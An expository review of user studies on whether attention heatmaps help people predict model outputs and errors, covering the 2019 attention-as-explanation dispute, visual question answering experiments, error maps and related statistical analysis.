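# User studies of attention heatmaps as explanations of model predictions

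## What an attention heatmap shows and how its value to people is tested

An attention heatmap colours the words of a text, or the regions of an image, according to their attention weights, which are numbers from inside the neural network that processed it. These weights set how much each word or region contributes to the mix of information that the network passes on at a given step. Researchers and developers often show heatmaps to people as explanations. For example, when a program labels a film review negative and shows the word "waste" in dark red, the reader gathers that "waste" was the reason. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) continues this practice with a system that predicts which statutes apply to a court case and presents the sentences with the highest attention weights as the explanation for each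 prediction.

User studies can test whether an attention heatmap is useful by checking whether people predict the model's answers better, or notice more of its errors, with the colours than without them. The results to expect depend a good deal on what the colours represent, so it helps to start with how they are calculated.

### From scores to colours

Most current language models are transformers, a network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. At each position in a text the network computes a list of numbers, the query, and compares it with another list, the key, that belongs to each word. The comparison is a dot product divided by the square root of the key's length, and it yields one score per word. The softmax function then turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into attention weights:

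$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}$$

If the words "dull", "film" and "a" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then multiplies each word's value, a third list of numbers, by the word's weight and adds up the results. The sum moves on through the network.

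A heatmap of this step would show "dull" in the darkest colour, but the formula limits what a reader can conclude from that. The weights are never negative, so a dark colour cannot distinguish a word that pushed the output towards "negative" from one that pushed against it. They always add up to one, so some words receive weight even when no word matters much. A weight also doesn't show the size of the value it multiplies. If each value were a single number, say 0.1 for "dull" and 2 for "film", then "dull" would add 0.07 to the sum and "film" about 0.5, so the paler word would contribute more. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, lists among the proposed corrections a 2020 method by Kobayashi and colleagues that addresses this problem by taking the magnitude of the vectors into account.

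A transformer also produces far more attention weights than a heatmap can show. In Vaswani and colleagues' model, the encoder (the part that reads the input) has six layers, each with eight attention computations, or heads, that run in parallel. Each head produces a weight from every token (a word or word piece that the network handles as a unit) to every token. A 20-token sentence therefore has 400 weights per head and 19,200 in the whole encoder, but the heatmap can show only 20, one per token.

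The designer of a heatmap has to decide which layer to draw from, which position's weights to show, and how to handle the heads. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), a study with medical experts, took the final layer and averaged over its heads to get one score per word. Averaging is simple, but it hides differences between heads. If one head places 0.9 on "not" and another places 0.9 on "good", the average gives both words the same middling shade, and readers can't tell that the heads did different things. In image models, averaging likewise collapses many heads into a single map. Such differences are plausible, since Vaswani and colleagues observed that individual heads in their models clearly learned different tasks. The choice of layer also matters, because by the final layer the vector at each position already contains information from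 other positions. Colour on "film" may therefore stand for something like "dull film". The designer must also choose between colour, brightness and bars, which affects how helpful readers find the result.

An attribution heatmap can look the same as an attention heatmap but mean something else, because its scores come from a different method. Gradient methods compute how much the output would shift if each part of the input changed very slightly. Leave-one-out methods delete a word, run the model again and record the difference. Grad-CAM, which many image studies use, relies on gradients to mark the regions that raised a chosen output. Other methods combine attention with gradients. Serrano and Smith (2019) deleted tokens to see how soon the model's decision flipped, and found that a ranking that combined each attention weight with its gradient identified the important words better than the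 weights alone, as *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) summarises. In 2020 Bastings and Filippova questioned why anyone should worry about attention as an explanation when methods built to measure importance already exist. Participants in an experiment usually cannot tell which kind of heatmap they are seeing, but readers of the experiment need to know, because a result obtained with Grad-CAM is not a result about attention weights.

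### The 2019 dispute

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) is the best-known challenge to attention heatmaps. It mainly studies recurrent networks, an older design, that read a text word by word in both directions and have a single attention step on top. Such a network gives each word one weight, so the heatmap can be drawn without averaging over heads or choosing a layer.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention with other measures of a word's importance. For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out, then compared the attention ranking with each of the other two using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the average τ was about 0.44 against gradients and 0.34 against leave-one-out. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, it fell to 0.07 against gradients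 for one of the two classes. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.5 and 0.8 across the tasks. This suggests that the low agreement comes from the recurrent network, where the vector at "waste" already holds information from neighbouring words, so the weight on that position doesn't measure the importance of "waste" alone.

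The second finding was that very different attention weights could often produce nearly the same output. For each text, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would keep the output nearly unchanged (within 0.01 for the classification tasks). In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the substitute weights emphasised "was", but the model's output was 0.01 in both cases. Randomly shuffling the original weights moved that output by a median of 0.006. The two heatmaps would give a reader different explanations of the same prediction. In some cases, such as hospital notes that the model classed as showing diabetes, changing the attention did change the output, probably because a few words in those notes carry most of the evidence.

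Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first finding and disputed the second. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them and chosen new weights separately for each text. An average film review has about 179 words and the model outputs a single number, so it is unsurprising that other weights can give the same output, but this does not show that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete alternative models, penalizing them for differing from the original's predictions and rewarding them for differing from its attention. They did find models that matched the predictions with different attention, although the attention differed less from the original's than Jain and Wallace's substitute weights had.

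Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the rival weights carried the same information as the originals. They used each set to weight the words in a very simple network that processes every word in isolation. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights on every word, and 0.700 with the rival weights. The rival weights did clearly worse than the originals on three of four datasets and equally well on the fourth, so trained attention captures something about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter still conceded that the existence of rival weights should worry anyone who wants the one true explanation of a prediction. In their view, attention offers one possible explanation, but Jain and Wallace had required it to be the only one.

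The reply seems to narrow the second finding without refuting it, and it does not change the finding that the correlations are weak.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

Neither paper tested how people respond to heatmaps. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that their own tests use proxy tasks without human evaluation, and that Jain and Wallace did not consult human judges either. Both papers study faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. Plausibility is a separate property, the degree to which the explanation looks right to a person. For example, "waste" is a plausible reason for a negative review and "was" is not, regardless of what happened inside the network.

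Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness can do harm. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

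Usefulness is a third property, and it does not follow from either of the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, yet people who see them will do better at their task, because the heatmap looks sensible exactly when the answer deserves trust. One can extend the example to show that an unfaithful heatmap could even help people predict the model's answers. If there are only two possible answers, a participant who knows the correct one and has noticed that highlighted punctuation signals an error can work out which answer the model gave.

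Conversely, a perfectly faithful display might be too intricate for anyone to use, or might tell people only what they would have guessed. A user study therefore cannot settle the 2019 dispute, and resolving that dispute would not show whether heatmaps help people. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human performance should not be used to judge faithfulness, though they grant that it matters for judging utility.

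### What the studies measure

In forward simulation, a person sees an input and its explanation and predicts the model's output, even if that output is wrong. If a model labels a photograph of a wolf "husky", the correct prediction is "husky". Jacovi and Goldberg trace the method to Doshi-Velez and Kim, who proposed it in 2017 for explanations that cannot make decisions by themselves.

In failure prediction, the participant judges only whether the model's answer is or will be correct, and need not name it. Somebody could do well at this and badly at forward simulation, for instance by recognising that blurry photographs are hard without any idea how the model will answer.

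Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a model matches the model's accuracy, case by case. A well-calibrated user accepts the model's right answers and overrides its wrong ones. High trust is therefore not a success in itself, and a persuasive display can lead users to accept wrong answers. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct.

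In an invented example of how this can go wrong, a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Users decide whether to accept each answer, first without a heatmap and then, on comparable questions, with one.

| | Right answers accepted (of 50) | Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | Sound decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without heatmap | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| With heatmap | 40 | 30 | 60 |

A sound decision here means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Users went from accepting 50 answers to accepting 70, with ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones. They were no better at telling the two apart, and their calibration did not improve. A researcher who measured only trust would still report a success.

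Users' overall accuracy can rise even if they get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the model in the example had been right on 80 questions, and the acceptance rates had risen as they do in the table, from 60% to 80% on right answers and from 40% to 60% on wrong ones. Sound decisions would have risen from 60 to 72, but only because users accepted more answers from a model that is usually right. Accepting every answer without looking at it would have produced 80 sound decisions. A study of calibration therefore needs to report reliance on right and wrong answers separately.

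Other studies measure how quickly and accurately people complete a task. A heatmap can improve speed without improving accuracy, since a reader who skips all the uncoloured text will finish sooner but may miss something. The easiest measure to collect is self-reported helpfulness. Carvallo and colleagues, for example, asked their experts to rate the highlighted words from 1 to 5 after each article. Ratings are relevant to whether people will want to use a heatmap, but they may not match its effect on performance.

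### Why a no-explanation baseline is needed

None of these scores means much without a comparison. Suppose participants who see heatmaps correctly predict 75% of a model's answers. If the model is right 75% of the time, participants who know the subject can reach that figure without any help from the heatmap, by answering each question themselves and assuming the model agrees. A no-explanation baseline, in which a comparison group does the same task without the heatmap, measures how well people do using their own knowledge. It also accounts for practice, since people tend to improve over a session with or without a heatmap.

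The baseline condition has to match the heatmap condition in everything except the heatmap. If one group sees the model's answer and a heatmap while the other sees neither, any difference between them might come from the answer. Comparing a heatmap only with another kind of explanation doesn't show whether either is better than no explanation. Carvallo and colleagues included a condition with the abstract in plain text, which is the right sort of comparison for a text display.

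Even a good baseline cannot show whether a heatmap helps because of which words it colours, since colouring any words may make people read more slowly or carefully. A researcher can test this by adding a group that sees the colours in random places. If that group improves just as much, the attention weights did not contribute to the improvement.

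## Predicting a visual question answering model's answers and failures

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives an image and a written question about it, such as "What color is the umbrella?", and returns a short answer. People can usually answer these questions themselves, so asking them to predict whether the model will answer correctly isolates how well they understand the model. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav et al., 2017) reported an early experiment of this kind, and *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu et al., 2018) reported an extended version. Practice with the model greatly improved people's predictions, while attention heatmaps made no detectable difference.

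### The experiment

The model chose each answer from a list of 1,000. It computed attention weights over both the regions of the image and the words of the question, so the researchers could show people a heatmap of its actual attention. When asked about the colour of a small object, the model often gave the dominant colour of the whole picture. It counted badly, and it had no way to reject a question, so it would name the colour of the grass in a picture without grass. Anyone who noticed these patterns could predict its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

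The 2018 study recruited 280 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw one of seven questions, paired with 100 images, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. The questions were about an animal's species, the time of day, people's activities, rain, the type of room, the number of people and an umbrella's colour.

In failure prediction, workers judged whether the model would answer correctly, without seeing its answer. In the other task, a form of forward simulation, they picked the model's exact answer from its list of 1,000. This second task used random images, most of which probably did not fit the question. If a question asks about an umbrella and the image contains none, knowing the right answer is little help, so workers had to learn what the model outputs in such cases.

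Some workers received feedback during practice. After each guess they learned whether the model had been right or, in the exact-answer task, what it had answered. Nobody received feedback during the test, which produced these scores:

| | Failure prediction | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "correct" | 58.29% | – |
| Always guessing the model's most common answer | – | 13.4% |
| Guessing its most common answer to each question | – | 31.43% |
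| People without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| People with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

Without feedback, people were only four percentage points more accurate than the simplest guess at predicting failures. In a broader test for the 2017 preprint, with questions sampled from about 1,400 common ones, they scored 59.88%, while always predicting success would have scored 61.52%. They were too optimistic, predicting success about 75% of the time.

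### What people learned from practice

Feedback improved failure prediction by 13.09 percentage points and exact-answer prediction by 29.84 points. Part of the second gain came from learning the model's most common answer to each question, such as "no" to "Is it raining?". Always guessing that answer would have scored 31.43%, but people with feedback scored about 20 points higher. They had also learned which kinds of picture led to which answers. For "What time is it?", they learned that the model gives periods such as "daytime" and never a clock time, and then learned which scenes led to each period.

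In a variant for the preprint, Chandrasekaran and colleagues replaced single practice images with montages of 4 to 16 images for which the model gave the same answer. During practice, people guessed the model's answer correctly 68.7% of the time for montages and 49.3% for single images. But on the test, where everyone saw single images, the montage group scored 41.6% and the ordinary feedback group 51.1%. The montages made the common pattern easy to see, but people then had trouble applying it to single images.

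Practice with feedback is therefore a serious alternative to explanation, and it needs no access to the inside of the model. But feedback on failures requires someone to know the correct answers. Each worker here also practised and was tested on a single question, so the experiment doesn't show whether practising on fifty pictures of umbrellas would help anyone predict the model's answers about rooms.

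### Three displays in three arrangements

The researchers tested three displays: an attention heatmap over the image and the words of the question, a Grad-CAM map for the model's top answer, and a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, with the answers themselves hidden.

They tried each display in three arrangements:

| Practice | Test | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
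| Feedback and display | Display | Feedback only |
| No feedback, no display | Display | No feedback |
| Feedback and display | No display | Feedback only |

The middle arrangement tests whether a display helps people who have never learned how the model behaves. The last tests whether people who practice with a display learn something they can use later without it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from the comparison group for any display, in any arrangement, on either task.

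In the preprint, which tested only the first arrangement, people with displays did slightly worse at naming exact answers. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they had found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the displays. Fifty images with a detailed map on each give people many chances to find a rule that happens to fit, such as that the model is right whenever the colour forms one compact patch, but fails on new images. This could plausibly explain the slightly lower scores, but the groups were small enough that chance could also explain them.

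### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

The 2018 paper does not report how many people were in each condition, but the numbers can be estimated from the total. The preprint used 84 people to test three displays on two tasks, which is 14 per display and task, and another 28 to compare feedback with no feedback. If each of the three arrangements in the 2018 paper had 84 people, the total would be 28 + 3 × 84 = 280, which matches the published figure. So each display group probably had 14 people. The groups used to compare feedback with no feedback probably had seven each, since the 28 people covered two tasks with and without feedback, although the preprint's description of two people per question would imply 14.

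With groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, whose individual scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the difference between the group averages is

$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. Suppose $\sigma$ is 10 percentage points in failure prediction, which seems reasonable because luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 6 points on a 50-image test when people are right 75% of the time. Two groups of 14 could then reliably detect a gain of about 11 points, while groups of 14 and 7 could detect a gain of about 13. The experiment could therefore reliably detect a heatmap's benefit only if it was roughly as large as the benefit of 50 rounds of feedback. If the heatmap added 5 points, the experiment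 would have missed the gain at least three times in four. Detecting 5 points reliably would take about 63 people per group.

The paper also supports its null result by noting that the groups' 95% confidence intervals overlap. Such intervals can overlap even when a direct test of the difference would be significant, so the overlap is weak evidence that the groups were alike.

None of this is evidence that the heatmaps helped. Eighteen comparisons without a significant gain make a large benefit unlikely. They are weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments would be, because many of them shared a comparison group. On the exact-answer task in particular, a benefit near the 30-point gain from feedback would have been hard to miss. The heatmaps could still have helped or hurt modestly.

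### Did the displays contain anything to find?

A display can fail to help people because they misread it or because it contains no useful information. For comparison with the human scores, Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict the model's failures. A network given features of the question and the image was right 65% of the time. Replacing the image features with Grad-CAM maps raised accuracy to 73.14%. The maps apparently contained information about failures that people might have used but did not use.

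It is understandable that people did not extract it, since the workers learned from 50 examples and the networks from about 81,000. People with feedback had also reached 75.75% without any map, so the maps may have shown them things they already knew. The researchers declined to draw conclusions about the relative abilities of people and networks. The study tested Grad-CAM, so its results can't show how much information the attention weights contained.

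A network given the five confidence values shown in the bars predicted whether the model was correct with only 61.43% accuracy, barely above the 58.29% from always guessing "correct". Even an ideal reader could therefore have gained little from the chart. A network given the probabilities of all 1,000 answers reached 81%, so most of the useful information was in the probabilities the chart left out.

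Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, asked a similar question about attention in three open vision-language models, newer systems that accept images and text and write free-form answers. The study had no human participants. Over 3,090 questions, whether the answer was correct had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of separate clusters in the attention map and −0.012 with the spread of the attention. A classifier with 11 attention features was right 52–55% of the time, which is close to chance. In a separate test, a more elaborate classifier ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 72.5% of the time (an AUROC of 0.725), compared with 50% for guessing. So attention holds some information about errors in these models too, but a person is unlikely to see it by looking at how concentrated the colours are. Checking whether the colours cover the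 relevant object may not help much either, since *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that such models often attend to the right evidence and still answer wrongly.

Asking each model the same question ten times gave a better hint of whether it was correct. The share of answers that agreed had a correlation of 0.429 with correctness. An interface could show users this share as easily as a heatmap.

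### Follow-up studies with people

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) reported a more favourable result. The study assigned 90 people to six groups of 15. The control group saw no explanations. One group saw an attention heatmap, another saw attention drawn over whole objects, and another could redraw the heatmap and watch the model's answer change. Of the remaining two groups, one saw a combination of labelled boxes, diagrams of how objects relate and written explanations, and the other saw all the kinds of explanation together. Everyone predicted whether the model would be correct and then saw the right answer and the model's top five answers, so the explanations were in addition to feedback.

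All the explanation groups predicted more accurately overall than the control group. The gain was statistically significant when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061). This is encouraging because users most need to spot wrong answers.

The p-values are probably too optimistic, though. The researchers used a chi-squared test, apparently on the 10,513 individual trials, and this test assumes that trials are independent. Trials by the same person aren't, because some people are simply better at the task. If each person contributes $m$ trials and a share $\rho$ of the variation in the outcomes lies between people, then $N$ trials carry about as much information as

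$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The heatmap group completed 1,826 trials, about 122 per person. With $\rho$ at only 0.05, they would be worth about 260. The control group's 4,124 trials would be worth about 280.

Participants had up to an hour, and the control group completed more than twice as many trials per person as the heatmap group. The heatmap group spent longer on each question because they had to inspect the explanations and rate their helpfulness before making a prediction. Some of the gain may have come from this slower, more careful looking, which the study could have checked by showing another group randomly placed colours.

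People who rated an explanation as more helpful made better predictions when the model was right but worse ones when it was wrong. Alipour and colleagues conclude that, when the model was wrong, the explanations people found most helpful were the more misleading ones. One would expect this pattern if a high rating partly means that the explanation convinced the person the model would be right.

*Multimodal Explanations* (2018) also reports that people were better at guessing whether a VQA model had answered correctly when they saw explanations. Those explanations combined a visual display with written text, and participants knew the correct answer. A sentence that justifies a wrong answer can easily reveal that answer, which a heatmap rarely does, so the result is weak evidence that heatmaps alone help.

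*The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes a second experiment, which tested whether attention heatmaps help people learn a model's general strengths. Participants watched a model answer 100 questions, in blocks with one question each about actions, attributes, objects and counting. After every block, they ranked the four types by how well the model had handled them, and the researchers compared these rankings with the model's true order of accuracy. For an older model, the final correlation was 0.757 without heatmaps and 0.805 with them, and the difference in the rankings over the session was not significant (p = 0.07). For a newer model, the final correlation was 0.611 without heatmaps and 0.921 with them, and the difference in the rankings was highly significant.

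Each group had only ten people, and much of the second difference comes from an unusually low score in the group without heatmaps. The newer model was also almost equally accurate on actions (88.35%) and attributes (86.63%), so part of the ranking depended on a gap that would be hard to notice in 25 blocks. Even a real improvement in ranking wouldn't show that users can predict individual failures, because a user who learns that a model counts badly can be careful with its counts but still can't tell which ones are wrong.

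### User studies of newer models

Newer models make fewer of the crude mistakes that people learned to anticipate in 2018, so the gains from practice and the null result for heatmaps may not carry over to them. There is little direct evidence. *Trust in Vision-Language Models* (2025) observes that studies of trust in these systems rarely involve users directly, and some that do, such as *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) and *Believing without Seeing* (2025), test written explanations rather than heatmaps.

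The closest recent counterpart is *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), which concerns questions about documents. Participants saw a heatmap for the question and a rectangle around the place where the model located its answer. According to the paper, they reliably told correct predictions from incorrect ones and could often recover the right answer from the visual explanations alone. The rectangle probably accounts for much of this success because it leads the user to a specific piece of text. Someone who asked for an invoice total can read the number inside the rectangle and see whether it is the total.

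## Why attention on the right region does not reveal a wrong answer

Attention heatmaps made no detectable difference to people's predictions in the VQA experiments of 2017 and 2018. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*. Users expect a correct answer when the heatmap highlights the part of the image that matters for the question, but the model in the study attended to that part almost equally whether its answer was right or wrong.

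### From 634,800 weights to 49

The model was a transformer with four layers of 12 heads each. It processed 115 input elements at once, of which 49 were the cells of a 7 by 7 grid over the image and 66 held other input, such as the words of the question. Each head therefore had 115 × 115 = 13,225 attention weights, and the 48 heads had 634,800 in total.

A user saw one map with 49 values, which came from averaging. If $\alpha^{(l,h)}_{ij}$ is the weight that element $i$ gives to element $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, then averaging over all layers, heads and receiving elements gives image cell $j$ the value

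$$A_j = \frac{1}{4 \cdot 12 \cdot 115} \sum_{l=1}^{4} \sum_{h=1}^{12} \sum_{i=1}^{115} \alpha^{(l,h)}_{ij}$$

Each value in the heatmap summarises 5,520 weights. The grid is also coarse: in a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, one cell covers about 91 by 69 pixels, so a small traffic light may fit inside a single cell. The map can show that the model attended to the light, but not whether the model took it to be red or yellow.

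### Recording where people look

To measure whether a map covered the right region, Ray and colleagues needed a record of that region. They used data from *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016). Das and colleagues gave online workers a blurred image and a question, and asked them to rub the mouse over the parts they needed to see. This sharpened those parts, which together formed a map of human attention.

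In the first version of the task, workers did not see the answer and often stopped sharpening too early. Someone counting players might sharpen two of them, answer "2" and never find the third. In the version that worked best, workers saw the correct answer and sharpened only as much as another person would need to answer the question. Other workers who answered from these partly sharpened images were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the whole image in focus. The sharpened regions therefore contained nearly everything a person needed. About 800 workers produced maps for 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions.

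Ray and colleagues define a map's relevance as its rank correlation with the human map for the same image and question. One ranks the cells of each map from most to least attended and compares the two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of cell $i$, and no ranks are tied, the correlation over $n$ cells is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Das and colleagues compared attention maps using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. Different people's maps for the same question had an average correlation of 0.623, while maps from 2016 VQA models had a correlation of about 0.25 to 0.26 with the human maps.

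A map can get a fairly high relevance score without depending on the question, because people's maps tend to be concentrated near the middle of the picture, where photographers put their subjects. An artificial map that marks the centre of every image had a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps, well above any of the models. When Das and colleagues removed all the human maps that correlated positively with the centre map, the best model's score fell from 0.264 to 0.114.

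Mouse movements are also only a substitute for tracking where people look. *AiR* (2020), which recorded people's eye movements as they answered visual questions, criticises the mouse data as less accurate and collected after the fact. But for Ray and colleagues' purpose, it matters more that the human map marks the evidence for the correct answer, which is in the same place whatever the model answers.

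### The relevance rule

Ray and colleagues found that attention heatmaps had a mean relevance of 0.32 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones, so a map's relevance did little to show whether an answer was right. Yet people who see a heatmap seem to expect a right answer when the map is relevant.

Bayes' rule shows how little such a map should change a user's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is right 60% of the time, and that the map looks relevant in 80% of the cases where it is right and 78% of the cases where it is wrong. Then

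$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{relevant}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.80}{0.6 \times 0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.78} \approx 0.61$$

The user's estimate rises only from 60% to 61%. If the map looked relevant in only 40% of the wrong cases, the same calculation would give 75%. The increase depends on how much the map's rate of looking relevant differs between right and wrong answers, and that rate barely differs when the map looks relevant in nearly every case.

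| | Looks relevant in 78% of wrong cases | Looks relevant in 40% of wrong cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is right, given a relevant map | 61% | 75% |
| Chance that the answer is right, given an irrelevant map | 58% | 33% |
| Sound decisions by a user who follows the rule | 57% | 72% |
| Sound decisions by a user who accepts everything | 60% | 60% |

In the first column, a user who follows the relevance rule makes slightly more mistakes than one who ignores the map. Following the rule means rejecting answers with irrelevant maps, but those answers still have a 58% chance of being right, so most of the rejections are mistakes.

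Relevance may still have contained some information despite the similar means of 0.32 and 0.31, because two sets of maps can have the same average but differ in spread. For example, wrong answers could have come with both very relevant and very irrelevant maps. But a user who applies the simple rule would gain little from such a difference.

The rule would also explain why, in the study by Alipour and colleagues, higher helpfulness ratings went with less accurate predictions when the model's answer was wrong. A map over the right object probably seems helpful to users, but it also encourages them to predict that the model will answer correctly.

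### Error maps

Ray and colleagues proposed a second display, the error map, to mark image regions where the model tends to make mistakes. They trained a separate network to predict whether the VQA model would fail on a given image and question, then applied Grad-CAM to that network to find the regions that contributed to its prediction. An error map is therefore an attribution heatmap for the failure predictor, not for the VQA model.

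The researchers' online gallery of 100 randomly chosen test cases, *Attention and Error Map Visualization*, advises users to expect a wrong answer if the error map is strong in the region the model attended to, and a right one if the error map is weak or lies elsewhere. For the question "Who uses this bathroom?", the model answers "people", but the reference answer is "patient". The error map is strong over the relevant region, which gives users a reason to doubt the answer even though the attention looks sensible. Attention alone can still expose some errors. When the model wrongly answered that a picture did not show a parking lot, its attention was on a car rather than the painted lines.

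The gallery also lists what the failure-predicting network concluded in each case, so one can check how good its warnings were. If an answer counts as right only when it exactly matches the reference answer, the VQA model was right 54 times. (This is a little harsh, since "kite" fails to match "kites".)

| | Network predicted failure | Network predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Answer was wrong (46) | 28 | 18 |
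| Answer was right (54) | 8 | 46 |

The network was correct in 74 of the 100 cases, but its warnings closely followed the question type. It predicted failure for all 14 colour questions, including six that the model answered correctly. Among 42 yes/no questions, it predicted failure once, for a correct answer, and missed all 12 wrong answers. Much of what it learned seems to be that colour questions are risky and yes/no questions are safer. A hundred cases are too few to confirm this, but a user could learn the same thing from a sentence of advice, without an attention map.

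### What users gained

In the user study, participants judged whether the model's answer was correct. They were right this often:

| Display | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.18% |
| Attention map | 56.87% |
| Attention and error maps, first version | 60.00% |
| Attention and error maps, second version | 60.13% |

With the attention map alone, people's accuracy was 0.31 percentage points below the no-explanation baseline, a negligible difference. Adding error maps raised accuracy by just over three points compared with attention alone and just under three compared with no explanation.

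One would like to know whether the error maps helped people tell right answers from wrong ones or only made them more suspicious. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are right, $a$ the share of right answers that users accept, and $r$ the share of wrong answers that they reject. Overall accuracy is then

$$\pi a + (1-\pi) r$$

Suppose a display full of warning colours makes users reject $u$ percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are right, users' accuracy changes by $(1 - 2\pi)u$. The change is zero when half of the answers are right, and accuracy falls when more than half are. If only 40% are right, rejecting 15 points more of both kinds would raise accuracy by three points, even though users would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

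The gallery's test cases contained slightly more right answers than wrong ones. If the user study had a similar mix, the gain could not be explained by users becoming equally suspicious of every answer. But people are rarely equally suspicious of everything. Users who have been too trusting will probably first doubt the answers that already looked shaky to them, which could raise their accuracy a little even if the error map highlighted nothing useful.

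The same overall gain can also come from different effects on trust. Suppose a test has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and users without error maps accept 70% of the right answers and reject 44% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 57%. Their accuracy would rise to 60% if they rejected 50% of the wrong answers and still accepted 70% of the right ones, or if they rejected 60% of the wrong answers but accepted only 60% of the right ones. In the second case, users catch many more errors but also reject one in seven of the right answers they used to accept. Which outcome is better depends on how much harm a missed error does.

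Users' scores rose from 56.87% to 60.13%, which does not match the "expected 30%" improvement over baselines in the paper's abstract by any of the usual calculations. The rise is a relative gain of 5.7%, a 7.6% reduction in mistakes, or, if pure guessing would score 50%, a 47% increase in users' advantage over guessing. The word "expected" suggests that the 30% is an estimate, perhaps based on the automatic measure of helpfulness that the paper also introduces, rather than a measured average. The documentation for the researchers' software, XAITK's *Generating Error Maps and Evaluating Attention and Error Maps*, states the gain more plainly as 3%, from 57% to 60%.

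The maps may also be an inefficient way to warn users. Somebody who ignored both maps and adopted the failure-predicting network's prediction would have judged 74 of the gallery's 100 cases correctly, or 73% with right and wrong answers weighted equally. That is about 13 points higher than participants scored in the user study. The gallery and the study may differ in difficulty, but the gap is large enough to suggest testing the error map against a line of text that reads "this answer is probably wrong".

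### Attention that is trained to look human

A developer might train for relevance if it makes a map convincing. Ray and colleagues did this for one of their displays, using an extra module trained to produce maps similar to the human ones. The display scored high on relevance but separated right answers from wrong ones less well. In their gallery, they note that this attention is nearly always relevant and centred, even when the answer is wrong.

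The result follows from the training target, a human map that depends on the image and the question but not on the VQA model's answer. A module that reproduced this map perfectly would show the same map for a right answer as for a wrong one. The map could then reveal errors only indirectly, for instance if some kinds of picture are harder than others. In the Bayes example, training raises the share of relevant-looking maps for both right and wrong answers, and the two rates converge.

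*Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (2017) describes a network trained on Das and colleagues' human attention data. Its maps had a correlation of 0.668 with human attention, higher than the 0.623 between different people. A network trained on thousands of people's maps learns something like their average, which usually resembles each person's map more than another person's map does. A heatmap can therefore look more typically human than a real person's attention and still not show whether the answer is right.

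Ray and colleagues therefore needed a better automatic measure than relevance, so that developers could compare maps without running a user study. On their measure, as XAITK describes it, a map for a right answer scores well if it covers the regions that people attended to, and a map for a wrong answer scores well if it covers the error-prone regions that Grad-CAM found. XAITK reports that this measure tracks users' prediction accuracy better than similarity to human attention does.

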